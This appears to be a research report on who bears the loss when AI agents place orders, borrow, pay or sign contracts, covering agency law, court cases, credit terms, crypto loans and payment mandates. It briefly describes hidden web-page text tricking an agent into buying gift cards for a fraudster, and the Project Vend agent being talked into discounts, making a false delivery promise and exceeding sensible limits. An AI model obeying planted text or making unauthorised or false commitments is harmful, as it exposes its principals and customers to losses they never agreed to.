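If courts apply the rules for human agents, the AI agent had no actual authority to place this order. The company may still have to pay, depending on what it led the seller to believe.

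| Circumstances of the order | Does apparent authority bind the company? |
|---|---|
| The company opened a purchasing account with the seller and connected the agent to it | Probably |
| The company had paid for several of the agent's earlier orders of about $10,000 | Probably |
| The agent told the seller that it could approve any amount, and the seller had no other evidence | No |
| The seller's records for the account showed the $5,000 limit | No |
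| The order was for $500,000 of equipment, and the seller knew that the company had three employees | Probably not |

The cases in the first two rows are likely to be common, because an agent needs an account, an email address or a payment method to buy anything, and the principal usually supplies them. A seller can point to that as the principal's own conduct. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions protects the principal much less than one the seller knows about.

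Under the Restatement, an undisclosed principal also can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a seller would reasonably have expected if it had known who the principal was. If the agent orders the equipment without saying whom it represents, the company may still owe the $12,000.

Reducing an agent's authority can also fail to protect the principal. Apparent authority lasts as long as the seller can reasonably believe the agent is authorized. If the company lowers the limit from $20,000 to $5,000 without telling a seller that has filled several $15,000 orders, the next $15,000 order will probably bind the company.

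Even if the agent had no authority, the company could still be bound if it accepts the deal afterward, which lawyers call ratification. A company that learns of the $12,000 order and then uses the equipment can hardly claim later that it never agreed to the purchase. A principal who finds an unwanted order should therefore object promptly.

### If software is only a tool

Those rules assume that the agent is a person. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, says that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. The test for actual authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" about its instructions, which is hard to determine for a language model. Agency law also gives a principal a claim against a human agent who disobeys instructions, and often gives the seller a claim against an agent who lacked authority, but software has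 no money of its own to pay either of them.

UETA's comments and UNCITRAL's guide both treat software as a tool. On this view, the $12,000 order is the company's own act, and the private limit has no more effect than a budget that a human buyer forgot to check. The company could escape the contract only for some other reason, such as mistake or fraud.

Treating software as a tool could be worse for the principal than treating it as an agent. If the seller relied only on the agent's claim that it could approve any amount, apparent authority wouldn't bind the company. A court that treated the agent as a tool might hold the company to the order because the claim came from the company's system. Neither UETA nor the Model Law determines which result applies. The guide says the Model Law's rule on attribution isn't meant to displace agency law, and UETA leaves existing rules on attribution in place.

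Some lawyers think new legal mechanisms are necessary. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical systems can confirm that an agent had permission to use a tool, but can't establish who is legally responsible for what it did or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose a registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company, with legal limits that software checks as the agent acts.

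The proposal would be most useful when several companies' agents work together and nobody can tell which one made a commitment. It is less obviously necessary when one company sends its own agent to buy from a known seller, because existing law already identifies the company as the responsible party.

The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, took a more modest approach in 2025 when it adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies could put in their own contracts, though the institute had not approved the draft as of May. Such terms could let a buyer and seller decide in advance which of an agent's actions bind its principal.

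### When the principal can plead mistake

If an agent orders 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, the mistake alone doesn't cancel the order. According to Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, US contract law lets a party escape a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake concerns a basic assumption behind the contract and materially harms that party, and the party doesn't bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable.

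A seller that ships thousands of mugs a week has no reason to question an order for 100. Stern and Greenwood give a harder example, in which an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent left the hotel a note mentioning the Texas conference, the hotel might have had reason to know about the mistake. Even then, the customer would have to show that the customer had not accepted the risk of such a mistake, and the agent's terms of service may put that risk on the customer.

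Section 10 of UETA covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 1 at an automated checkout. Stern and Greenwood read it too broadly when they suggest that it lets customers reverse an agent's errors if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct them. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains in its comments that an error by the electronic agent itself generally falls under the law of mistake, unless the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. A principal whose agent ordered too many mugs therefore can't count on section 10.

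UNCITRAL's Model Law contains an optional rule for countries that want more protection. Under this rule, the seller can't rely on an agent's action if the principal couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it. The rule might protect a ten-person company whose agent ordered 1,000 desks from a seller that knew the company's size, but it would do little about an ordinary-looking order for $12,000.

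The first condition may become harder to meet as agents' errors become better known. Blycha and colleagues argue, in discussing negligence, that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions make such harm foreseeable to anyone who deploys an agent. A seller could argue on the same grounds that the principal should have expected the order.

### Quoine v. B2C2: trades at 250 times the market price

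The best-known appeal decision on mistakes in automated contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. On April 19, 2017, Quoine's price-quoting program malfunctioned because staff had not updated some of its systems. Few offers remained on the exchange, and its software began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade.

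B2C2's programmer had set the algorithm to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if it lacked the market data to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's software bought at B2C2's price for the customers whose positions it was closing, and B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said completed orders were irreversible.

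Four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing B2C2's trades (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020). Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had mistakenly believed they would pay close to the market price and B2C2 knew this. Since no human at B2C2 had made the trades, the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

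According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the algorithm's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The court considered what the programmer knew from when the program was written until the contract was formed. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price to protect the firm when market data ran out, so the defense of unilateral mistake failed. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the trades to be reversed because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have known that something had gone badly wrong.

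The decision shows that principals cannot count on courts to cancel an absurd trade made by software. The seller kept the benefit of selling at about 250 times the market rate because its programmer had not set out to exploit a mistake.

However, the court's reasoning depended on the kind of software. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* notes that the judges treated the programmer's knowledge as relevant because an algorithm generally does only what its programmer told it to. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that a deterministic algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model may not, and the engineers who trained the model usually know nothing about the deal. A court might look instead at what the principal knew when it instructed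 the agent. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this question but left it to judges.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a promise by a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight after a death in the family. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling, according to Hong and Foster in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. Moffatt paid the full fare and asked for a partial refund, which the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after the trip.

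Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission", according to the law firm Lerners. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

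The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had carelessly given a customer false information and the customer had lost money by relying on it. Many accounts describe the case as a ruling that a company must keep its chatbot's promises, but the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. The law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analyzed the problem only superficially. Other courts don't have to follow it.

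A principal may also have to compensate someone who relied on an agent's promise, even if the agent had no authority to make it.

No reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a contract that a language-model agent makes against its instructions binds the principal. The newer cases that lawyers cite concern other questions. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent, but the alleged agent was the company, not its software. According to Blycha and colleagues, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns safeguards for AI models.

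### Promises that have no price

A program that checks only the price of a contract can miss promises that cost much more. Four kinds are common in business contracts.

| Promise | What the agent agrees to | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Covers a supplier's losses from the customer's use of a $20-a-month image service | $65,000 if a copyright claim costs the supplier $40,000 plus $25,000 in legal fees |
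| Warranty | Tells the buyer of a $3,000 machine that it can do the work of a $6,000 one | $3,500 if the machine is really worth $2,500 |
| Exclusivity | Buys all 20,000 boxes the company needs from one supplier at 80 cents each | $6,000 if a rival starts charging 50 cents |
| Delivery | Sells 500 parts at $20 each before buying them | $10,000 if the parts then cost $40 each |

An indemnity is dangerous because it often comes with a cheap purchase. The image service costs $240 a year, and an agent that compares services by price has no reason to examine the other terms. Unless the contract has a cap that applies to the indemnity, total exposure is unlimited. A duty to defend the supplier can also create legal fees even when the claim against it fails.

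The principal might argue that an agent with authority to buy a $20 subscription had no apparent authority to accept an unlimited indemnity. The seller would reply that anyone allowed to buy the service is allowed to accept its usual terms. That reply is stronger for a standard clause than for one the agent negotiated. Companies that build shopping agents may already have accepted such terms. Stern and Greenwood found that many providers of language models require these companies to give one-way indemnities and accept uncapped liability for certain claims.

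Under US sales law, a seller's factual statement about goods can become a warranty in the contract if it helps to persuade the buyer, even if it doesn't use the word "warranty". An agent that writes hundreds of product descriptions could therefore make hundreds of warranties. In the table's example, the buyer can claim $3,500, the difference between the machine's promised value of $6,000 and its actual value of $2,500. A claim for negligent misrepresentation might recover only $500, the difference between the $3,000 price and the actual value. The buyer might claim more in either case if the machine caused other losses.

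An exclusivity agreement can cost the principal money without requiring a specific payment. A company bound to one supplier might pay $16,000 for boxes that a rival sells for $10,000. If the company switches to the rival anyway, the original supplier can claim the profit it lost on the orders.

A delivery promise can create an unlimited loss, much like selling an uncovered call. If the agent sells *N* units at price *P* and later has to buy them at price *M*, the loss is

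**Loss = *N* × (*M* − *P*)**

Refusing to deliver usually doesn't avoid liability. The buyer can get the parts elsewhere and claim the difference in price, plus a refund of anything already paid.

The agent can also have a large balance while its principal is exposed to a large loss. Suppose the customer pays the full $10,000 in advance, which raises the agent's balance from $5,000 to $15,000. The agent needs at least some of that money to buy the parts. If it spends the $10,000 on something else and the parts rise to $40 each, the principal needs $20,000 to fill the order and has only $5,000 of the agent's money left.

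### What happened when Claude ran a shop

In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs tested how an agent behaves as a seller. They put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while humans restocked the shelves.

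Claudius took orders for cubes of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, after an employee asked for one as a joke. It quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost and sold many of them at a loss. It also let customers talk it into discounts and gave some items away. It once told customers that it would deliver products in person, which a program cannot do.

The losses were small, and Anthropic ran the shop for its own employees. In an ordinary business, the same behavior could leave the principal with binding orders to fill at a loss. If the agent sold 100 cubes for $60 each before finding out that they cost $100 each, the principal would lose $4,000 by filling the orders. A limit on payments would make matters worse if it stopped the agent from buying the cubes after it had promised to deliver them.

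Anthropic's second report, published in December 2025, describes a larger experiment with newer models and an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. An employee asked whether the shop would like to sign a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents were keen until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

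If the contract had been for 20,000 pounds of onions at 50 cents a pound, the shop would have owed $10,000 in January. If the market price had fallen to 30 cents by then, the shop could have resold the onions for only $6,000, assuming it found a buyer before they rotted.

The legal objection may have been wrong. The 1958 law bans onion contracts made on a board of trade or under its rules, and a private agreement to buy real onions might fall outside it. The shop avoided the commitment because a human happened to object that the deal was illegal. Nobody can rely on that objection to stop a contract to buy potatoes, which the law doesn't cover.

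Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. An employment contract can create wage, tax and other legal obligations that continue well after the agent's task ends.

Anthropic reported some improvement after it made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering customers. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Such research would reduce losses from careless sales, but it doesn't limit how many orders an agent can accept or how much they cost to fill if prices rise later.

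### Why the AI supplier rarely pays

A principal who has to honor a bad contract usually can't recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers typically provide their software "as is", without promising that it will be accurate or suitable for the customer's purpose. Even a customer who configured the agent correctly may therefore bear the whole loss.

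Many supplier contracts also exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, which are among the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. They cap any remaining liability, often at the fees the customer paid. Suppose the company with the unwanted $12,000 equipment order pays $50 a month for its agent, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees. The company can recover at most $600 from the supplier, and may recover nothing if the loss falls under one of the exclusions. It would have to resell the equipment to recover more.

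Claims from third parties are also hard to pass on to the AI's supplier. Some suppliers promise to cover claims that their AI's output infringed someone's intellectual property, though usually with many conditions. Clifford Chance notes that standard indemnities generally don't cover an agent's own acts, such as sending incorrect orders to a company's suppliers or misleading its customers. If the agent accepted an uncapped indemnity and a $65,000 claim followed, the principal might owe all of it, while the AI supplier's liability was capped at $600.

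Some countries don't allow companies to exclude certain liabilities, such as those for death or injury caused by negligence, and consumers may have further rights. These rules are unlikely to help a business whose agent bought too much. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap or a broader indemnity, but Clifford Chance warns that this may not be possible for off-the-shelf tools. Customers of those tools have to limit what the agent can agree to.

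## Invoices on credit terms, card credit and loans

A company with a good reputation can often receive goods weeks before it pays for them. An agent that orders through the company's account gets the same terms, so it can buy far more than its balance would cover.

### A $20,000 order that costs nothing today

Businesses often buy on terms such as "net 30", which require the buyer to pay the whole invoice within 30 days. These terms still dominate corporate purchasing, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026).

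Suppose the agent with the $5,000 balance orders $20,000 of laptops on 60-day terms from a supplier that already knows its principal.

| Day | Event | What the principal owes | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent places the order | Nothing yet | $0 |
| 1 | The supplier confirms the order | A commitment to take the laptops and pay $20,000 | $0 |
| 10 | The laptops arrive and the company keeps them | $20,000, payable later | $0 |
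| 12 | The supplier sends an invoice | $20,000, payable by day 72 | $0 |
| 72 | Payment is due | $20,000 | The cap blocks the payment |

The commitment begins on day 1. Under US sales law, a supplier can also accept an order by promptly shipping the goods, without confirming the order first. The invoice usually starts the 60-day payment period, but it doesn't create the debt, so a program that watches for invoices would detect this order 11 days late.

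Canceling becomes more expensive as the order progresses. Before the supplier accepts, the company can normally withdraw without paying anything. If it backs out between day 1 and delivery, the supplier can resell the laptops and claim the difference. If the supplier resold them for $17,000 and spent $500 arranging the sale, the company would owe $3,500. If the company keeps the laptops, the supplier can claim the full price. Goods made to order are hard to resell, so even an early cancellation may cost almost as much as the order.

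A payment cap can push an agent toward credit. If one supplier wants $20,000 in advance and another offers 60 days to pay, a cap below $20,000 blocks only the first purchase. The cap can also make the agent miss the discount some suppliers offer for paying early, such as 2% off an invoice paid within 10 days instead of 30. On a $20,000 invoice, a buyer who waits pays $400 extra to keep $19,600 for another 20 days, equivalent to about 37% annual interest.

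### Orders that fit the balance one at a time

Now suppose the agent places five orders of $4,000 on 60-day terms, each with a different supplier. Each supplier sees an ordinary order for $4,000. A program that compares each order with the balance approves all five, because nothing has been paid and the balance is still $5,000. The principal then owes $20,000.

Steady buying has the same effect. If the agent orders $500 of stock a day and pays for each order 72 days later, it will have ordered $36,000 of goods by the time the first payment is due. As with cloud bills, the amount owed is the daily rate multiplied by the delay. To keep its unpaid orders within $5,000, the agent could order only about $69 of stock a day.

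Sales may bring in enough to pay the invoices, but if the agent has misjudged demand, its bank balance won't show the mistake for more than two months.

### What a monthly card cap limits

With a credit card, the bank pays the merchant and the cardholder owes the bank. Robinhood launched a version for agents in May 2026, open to holders of its Gold Card. About 700,000 people held that card, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents*. The payment companies Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for agents.

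Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* explains that the agent gets the number of a separate virtual card and enters it at a shop's checkout. Customers must set a monthly limit unless they choose to approve each purchase.

This card isn't secured by a deposit, so a customer with a monthly limit of $5,000 can owe that much at the end of the first month without having set any money aside. The limit caps each month's purchases, not the total debt, so a customer who made no payments could owe $15,000 plus interest and late fees after three months. If the limit resets with the calendar month, the agent could also spend two months' limits in two days, as with Google's spend caps.

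The main account's credit limit is a firmer ceiling. Robinhood tells Gold Card customers that they can only complete purchases within their available credit. The agent's card belongs to the same account, so its purchases presumably use up credit that the customer may want for something else.

Other lenders sometimes allow borrowing above the credit limit. Wells Fargo's agreement for a business credit line lets the bank authorize transactions above the limit and makes the customer liable for them. A company with such an agreement can't rely on its credit limit to cap what an agent could borrow.

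### When the agent buys the wrong thing

US law generally limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. This limit probably doesn't cover an agent that ignores its instructions, because use is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. According to *Comment for 1026.12*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, if a cardholder gives a card to someone who then exceeds their authority, the cardholder is liable until the card issuer learns that the person may no longer use the card.

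| What happened | What the cardholder probably owes |
|---|---|
| The agent misread a $300 limit and spent $3,000 | $3,000 |
| The agent bought something after the cardholder told the issuer to stop accepting its purchases | Nothing |
| A thief copied the card number from the agent's files and used it online | Nothing |
| Hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into buying gift cards for a fraudster | Unsettled |

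The cardholder owes nothing for the thief's purchases, not even $50, because under the commentary cardholders are not liable when someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on a card.

It is harder to decide whether the gift card purchase was unauthorized. The commentary counts a transaction as unauthorized if somebody initiated it through fraud. The cardholder could argue that the fraudster initiated the purchase by planting the text. The issuer could reply that the agent initiated it, using a card that the cardholder had provided.

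Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers disputes between customers and their banks largely settled, because people who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for the resulting payments. This may be a little too confident, since the commentary's examples of someone who exceeds their authority are both people, a family member and a coworker, rather than software. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026 and describes the authority test as untested for them. Even so, a cardholder who deliberately gave an agent the card number would have trouble persuading a court that the agent's purchases should be treated like a stranger's.

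Consumers can also dispute a card purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the loss in these disputes. This right is less useful when the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves only an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The airline has done nothing wrong, and existing statutes don't settle whether the company that provided the agent has to compensate the user.

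American Express promised in April 2026 to go further and protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided that the agent is registered and sends American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. The specifications for registration are still under development, according to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*.

The rules for other payments protect the principal less. According to Goodwin, if a consumer gives an agent the credentials for a bank account, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorized even when they go beyond what the consumer intended. A company is generally bound by a transfer if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The $50 limit applies to business credit cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up.

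### Loans with and without recourse

Card debts and unpaid invoices are usually unsecured, so the creditor relies entirely on its claim against the principal. With a secured loan, the principal's exposure depends on whether the lender has recourse to the principal for any debt the collateral doesn't cover.

Suppose an agent borrows $10,000 against equipment worth $12,000, spends the money and doesn't repay it. The lender sells the equipment for $7,000. If the loan has recourse, the principal still owes $3,000. If it doesn't, the lender has to absorb that $3,000. For a debt of *B* and collateral that sells for *C*, the two results are

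**Debt left with recourse = *B* − *C*, or zero if the collateral covers the debt**

**Debt left without recourse = zero**

Business loans usually have recourse, and lenders to small companies often ask the owner for a personal guarantee. An agent that borrows on a company credit line the owner has guaranteed could therefore put the owner's savings at risk, even though the company is legally separate. Loans without recourse commonly still allow recourse for fraud or false statements, so an agent that invented revenue figures for an application could remove the borrower's protection.

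New borrowing can also breach the terms of an existing loan. Many business loan agreements restrict further debt, and a breach may let the bank demand early repayment. If a company owes its bank $200,000 under such an agreement, an unapproved $5,000 loan taken by its agent could let the bank demand the whole $200,000 at once. National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026) suggests that lenders to companies that depend heavily on AI may also require them to keep reasonable controls over it, but that such terms are unlikely to become standard soon.

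### Borrowing against cryptocurrency

A bank has to identify a customer before lending, but lending programs on a blockchain generally accept any wallet that posts enough collateral. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, therefore expects agents to experiment there first. Agent Credit, which lets agents borrow through the lending program Aave, came out in February (Product Hunt, *Agent Credit*, 2026). Morpho, a rival to Aave, released its own tools for agents in April.

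Suppose an agent deposits $5,000 of ether and borrows $3,000 of USDC. Aave measures the safety of such a loan by its health factor.

**Health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt**

The liquidation threshold is a percentage set for each type of collateral. At 80%, the health factor is 5,000 × 0.8 / 3,000, or 1.33. If the health factor drops below 1, which happens here when ether falls by more than 25%, anyone can repay some of the debt and take collateral at a discount.

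If the price of ether halved before anyone liquidated the loan, the collateral would be worth $2,500 against a debt of $3,000. Like many crypto venues, Aave can't pursue the wallet's owner for the remaining $500, so its lenders or reserves bear the loss. An agent that had already spent the $3,000 would have lost the full $5,000 it had put up as collateral, but its principal would owe nothing more.

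An agent can increase its risk by using the borrowed USDC to buy more ether, depositing that and borrowing again. If it starts with $5,000 and borrows 60% of each new deposit, it can eventually hold $12,500 of ether and owe $7,500. Liquidation still begins after a 25% fall in ether's price, but by then the agent has lost $3,125 instead of the $1,250 it would have lost without the repeated borrowing, though this is still less than its original $5,000.

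A programming contest project described by Chainlink limits such borrowing to $100 per loan and $200 per day. It also blocks any loan that would bring the health factor below 1.6, the level at which the collateral can lose 37.5% of its value before liquidation. The program made six real loans, which shows that the checks can run but gives little evidence of how they would perform in a crash.

The principal can lose more than the agent deposited. Aave lets a depositor delegate borrowing power to another wallet, and the resulting debt counts against the depositor's own collateral. A principal who had $50,000 on Aave and gave an agent an unlimited borrowing allowance could lose most of that money, even if the agent's wallet started empty. Companies that lend against cryptocurrency under ordinary contracts may also be able to recover more than the collateral, depending on the terms.

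### Flash loans

A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the blockchain cancels every step of the transaction, including the loan.

Suppose an agent sees a token selling for less on one exchange than on another. It borrows $1 million, buys the token on the cheaper exchange and sells it on the other for $1,003,000. The loan has a 0.05% fee, so the agent repays $1,000,500 and keeps $2,500, less the network's charge for processing the transaction. If the sale brings in only $999,000, the agent can't repay the loan from the proceeds, so the transaction fails and the agent pays only the network's charge.

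An agent with $5,000 can therefore trade with 200 times its balance and owe the lender nothing afterward. However, if the trading program can also draw on the agent's wallet, it may take the missing $1,500 from there and complete the trade at a loss. The program can prevent this with a final step that cancels the transaction if it would leave the wallet with less money.

Flash loans can still lead to legal claims. In March 2023 an attacker used them to exploit a flaw in the lending program Euler and take about $197 million, most of which the attacker later returned. If an agent looking for profitable trades exploited a similar flaw, the victims could seek the full amount from the agent's principal.

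### What lenders have offered agents

Several start-ups now lend directly to agents, usually to let the agents pay for online services through x402, a system that lets programs pay for each request as they make it. These lenders differ widely in what they accept as security.

Loans are safest for the principal when the agent secures them with its own cash. In an example from Floe's *Agent Operators*, an agent deposits $10,000 of USDC to borrow $9,500. The loan and the collateral are in the same currency, so a fall in price can't leave a shortfall.

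Moloc lends without collateral but starts with small amounts. A new agent can borrow $10, and one that has repaid 500 loans can borrow $750. The limits apply to each wallet, and a program can create wallets at almost no cost. An agent with 100 new wallets could borrow $1,000 unless Moloc links the wallets to each other.

t54 bases its ClawCredit credit lines on an audit of the agent's code and records of its reasoning. It requires an invitation, and for now a human has to make the repayments. Its sample reminder program alerts the user only when a payment is due within three days, so a principal who relied on it might not hear about the debt any sooner.

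ClawCash, which SKALE Network's *ClawCash Launches on SKALE* (2026) calls a credit card for AI agents, charges a flat 30% on overdue balances, so a missed payment of $500 would become a debt of $650. ClawCash blocks further borrowing on day 21 and closes the account on day 30.

Bank of Bots announced what it called the world's first loan issued to and managed by an AI agent. The agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money without a human taking part at the time. But The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* reports that the agent's human operator had first passed an identity check. FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the loan was based only partly on the agent's past transactions. If the agent fails to repay, the operator is the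 obvious person for the lender to pursue.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes letting agents borrow against their reputations, because an agent with no assets can't get a secured loan. The risk of a damaged reputation would discourage default only if the agent couldn't start again under a new identity, and the damage wouldn't repay the lender.

Most of these lenders are small, but more money is entering the market. In August 2026 Natural, which builds payment systems for agents, obtained a $100 million credit facility from the investment firm Upper90 to fund its lending.

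### Whether lenders' own checks are enough

Lenders don't want to lend money they can't recover, so their checks keep debts small for an agent with no credit record and no company behind it. Moloc's first loan of $10 is a fair indication of what such an agent can borrow on its own.

An agent that uses a solvent company's accounts borrows on the company's credit record, so the more creditworthy the company, the more the agent can borrow. Suppose a distributor buys from ten suppliers, each of which allows it $50,000 of credit. Its agent has a balance of $5,000 but can order $500,000 of goods. Each supplier has checked that the distributor can pay, but this check doesn't establish whether the distributor wants the goods.

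Suppliers also tend to check a customer when it opens an account, perhaps years before it connects an agent. They may question an order that is much larger than usual, but five $4,000 orders wouldn't attract attention if the company often places orders of that size. For new loans, banks increasingly let AI score the borrower and draft the loan memo, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Bankers may still make the decision, but they could be relying on an AI summary of an application that the borrower's agent wrote.

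A principal can make a supplier's check more useful by asking the supplier to give the agent a separate account with a low credit limit. The supplier would then know the limit and would find it harder to claim that the agent had apparent authority to exceed it. The principal would have to divide the budget among its suppliers, because ten accounts with $5,000 limits would still let the agent owe $50,000.

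## Controls that act at the moment of payment

A supplier's credit limit protects the principal only if the supplier agrees to set one. Payment controls are easier to arrange because the principal sets them with its own bank, card issuer or wallet provider. Gong counts an agent as taking part in finance once it can "create or discharge obligations". A payment control acts only when the agent pays an obligation, so it does not stop the agent from creating one.

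### What each control checks

| Control | What it checks before allowing a payment | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction cap | The amount of the payment | Any number of payments below the cap |
| Cap over a period | The amount plus earlier payments in the period | Another full limit in the next period |
| Merchant list | Who receives the money | Any purchase from a listed merchant |
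| Single-use virtual card | Whether anyone has used the number before, and usually the amount | One bad purchase within the limit |
| Signed mandate | The signatures and the limits the user approved | Anything the user set no limit on |
| Wallet policy | The amount, the recipient, the type of money and recent spending | Any payment that fits the rules |
| Human approval | Whatever the approval screen shows | A small payment under a large contract |

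A per-transaction cap does little by itself, because an agent with a $10 cap can still spend $5,000 in 500 payments. A cap on total spending over a period prevents this. A rolling cap, which counts payments over a window such as the previous 30 days, also avoids the month-end reset that weakens Google's spend caps.

When an agent enters a card number at a shop's checkout, the shop asks the card issuer to approve the charge. The request includes the amount, the shop's identity and its type of business, but normally not the contract the customer has accepted. Shops can sometimes collect money without requesting approval first. *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, from the business payment software company Dakota, lists a separate status for card charges that settle without earlier approval. A card limit can therefore fail to stop a charge that a wallet would stop if it had to sign every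 payment.

### A $199 purchase under a signed mandate

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for online authentication. An AP2 mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may pay. A mandate is open while it contains only limits, and closed once it names a particular purchase.

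AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes an example in which an agent with a $200 limit buys limited-edition sneakers for $199. If the user is away during the purchase, the agent follows the steps in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of the sneakers from one shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to the same shop. Both expire after an hour.
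2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the user the limits. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates, using the user's key or one belonging to the company that provides the agent.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout record with the final price of $199.
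4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. They name the shop, the card and the amount, and contain a code computed from the shop's checkout record, so nobody can use them for a different cart.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures and compares the payment with the user's limits. If everything matches, it releases a payment token.
6. The shop checks that the cart contains what the user allowed. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this purchase and takes the payment.

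If the shop had charged $201, the credential provider would have had to refuse and return a receipt with an error. The agent couldn't raise the limit itself, because any change would invalidate the signature from step 2. If the shop or the credential provider can't tell whether a purchase fits the limits, it can bring the user back to approve it in person.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make all these checks, even when a company uses a language model for other parts of the sale. However, it allows one company to fill several or all of the roles. If the company that built the agent is also the credential provider, the user depends on that company to keep the two roles separate.

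AP2 can also limit repeated payments. For example, a user's mandate could allow one payment a month, at most 12 times, within a total budget of $4,800. Before each payment, the verifier adds the new amount to what the agent has already paid under that mandate, and refuses the payment if the total exceeds the budget. Each budget covers only one mandate, so an agent with three mandates of $4,800 could pay $14,400.

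Unclear units and incomplete enforcement could weaken these limits. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but its example value is 100.50, and its example budget of 1000.00 looks like dollars. Software that confused the two units could allow 100 times what the user intended. FARIGATE, a product that checks agents' mandates, records AP2's budget and recurrence limits but does not yet enforce them.

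AP2 also relies on the agent's software to avoid using one open mandate for two purchases at once. Credential providers may reject the second purchase but don't have to. A deceived agent might therefore be able to make two $199 purchases under a mandate meant for one.

The limits in a mandate are optional too. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) finds that AP2's sample agent for users who are present creates mandates with no limits, though the risk is lower because the user approves the final cart. The sample agent for absent users does set a price range and a list of merchants. If a developer leaves these out, the agent's signatures are still valid, but the credential provider has no limits to enforce.

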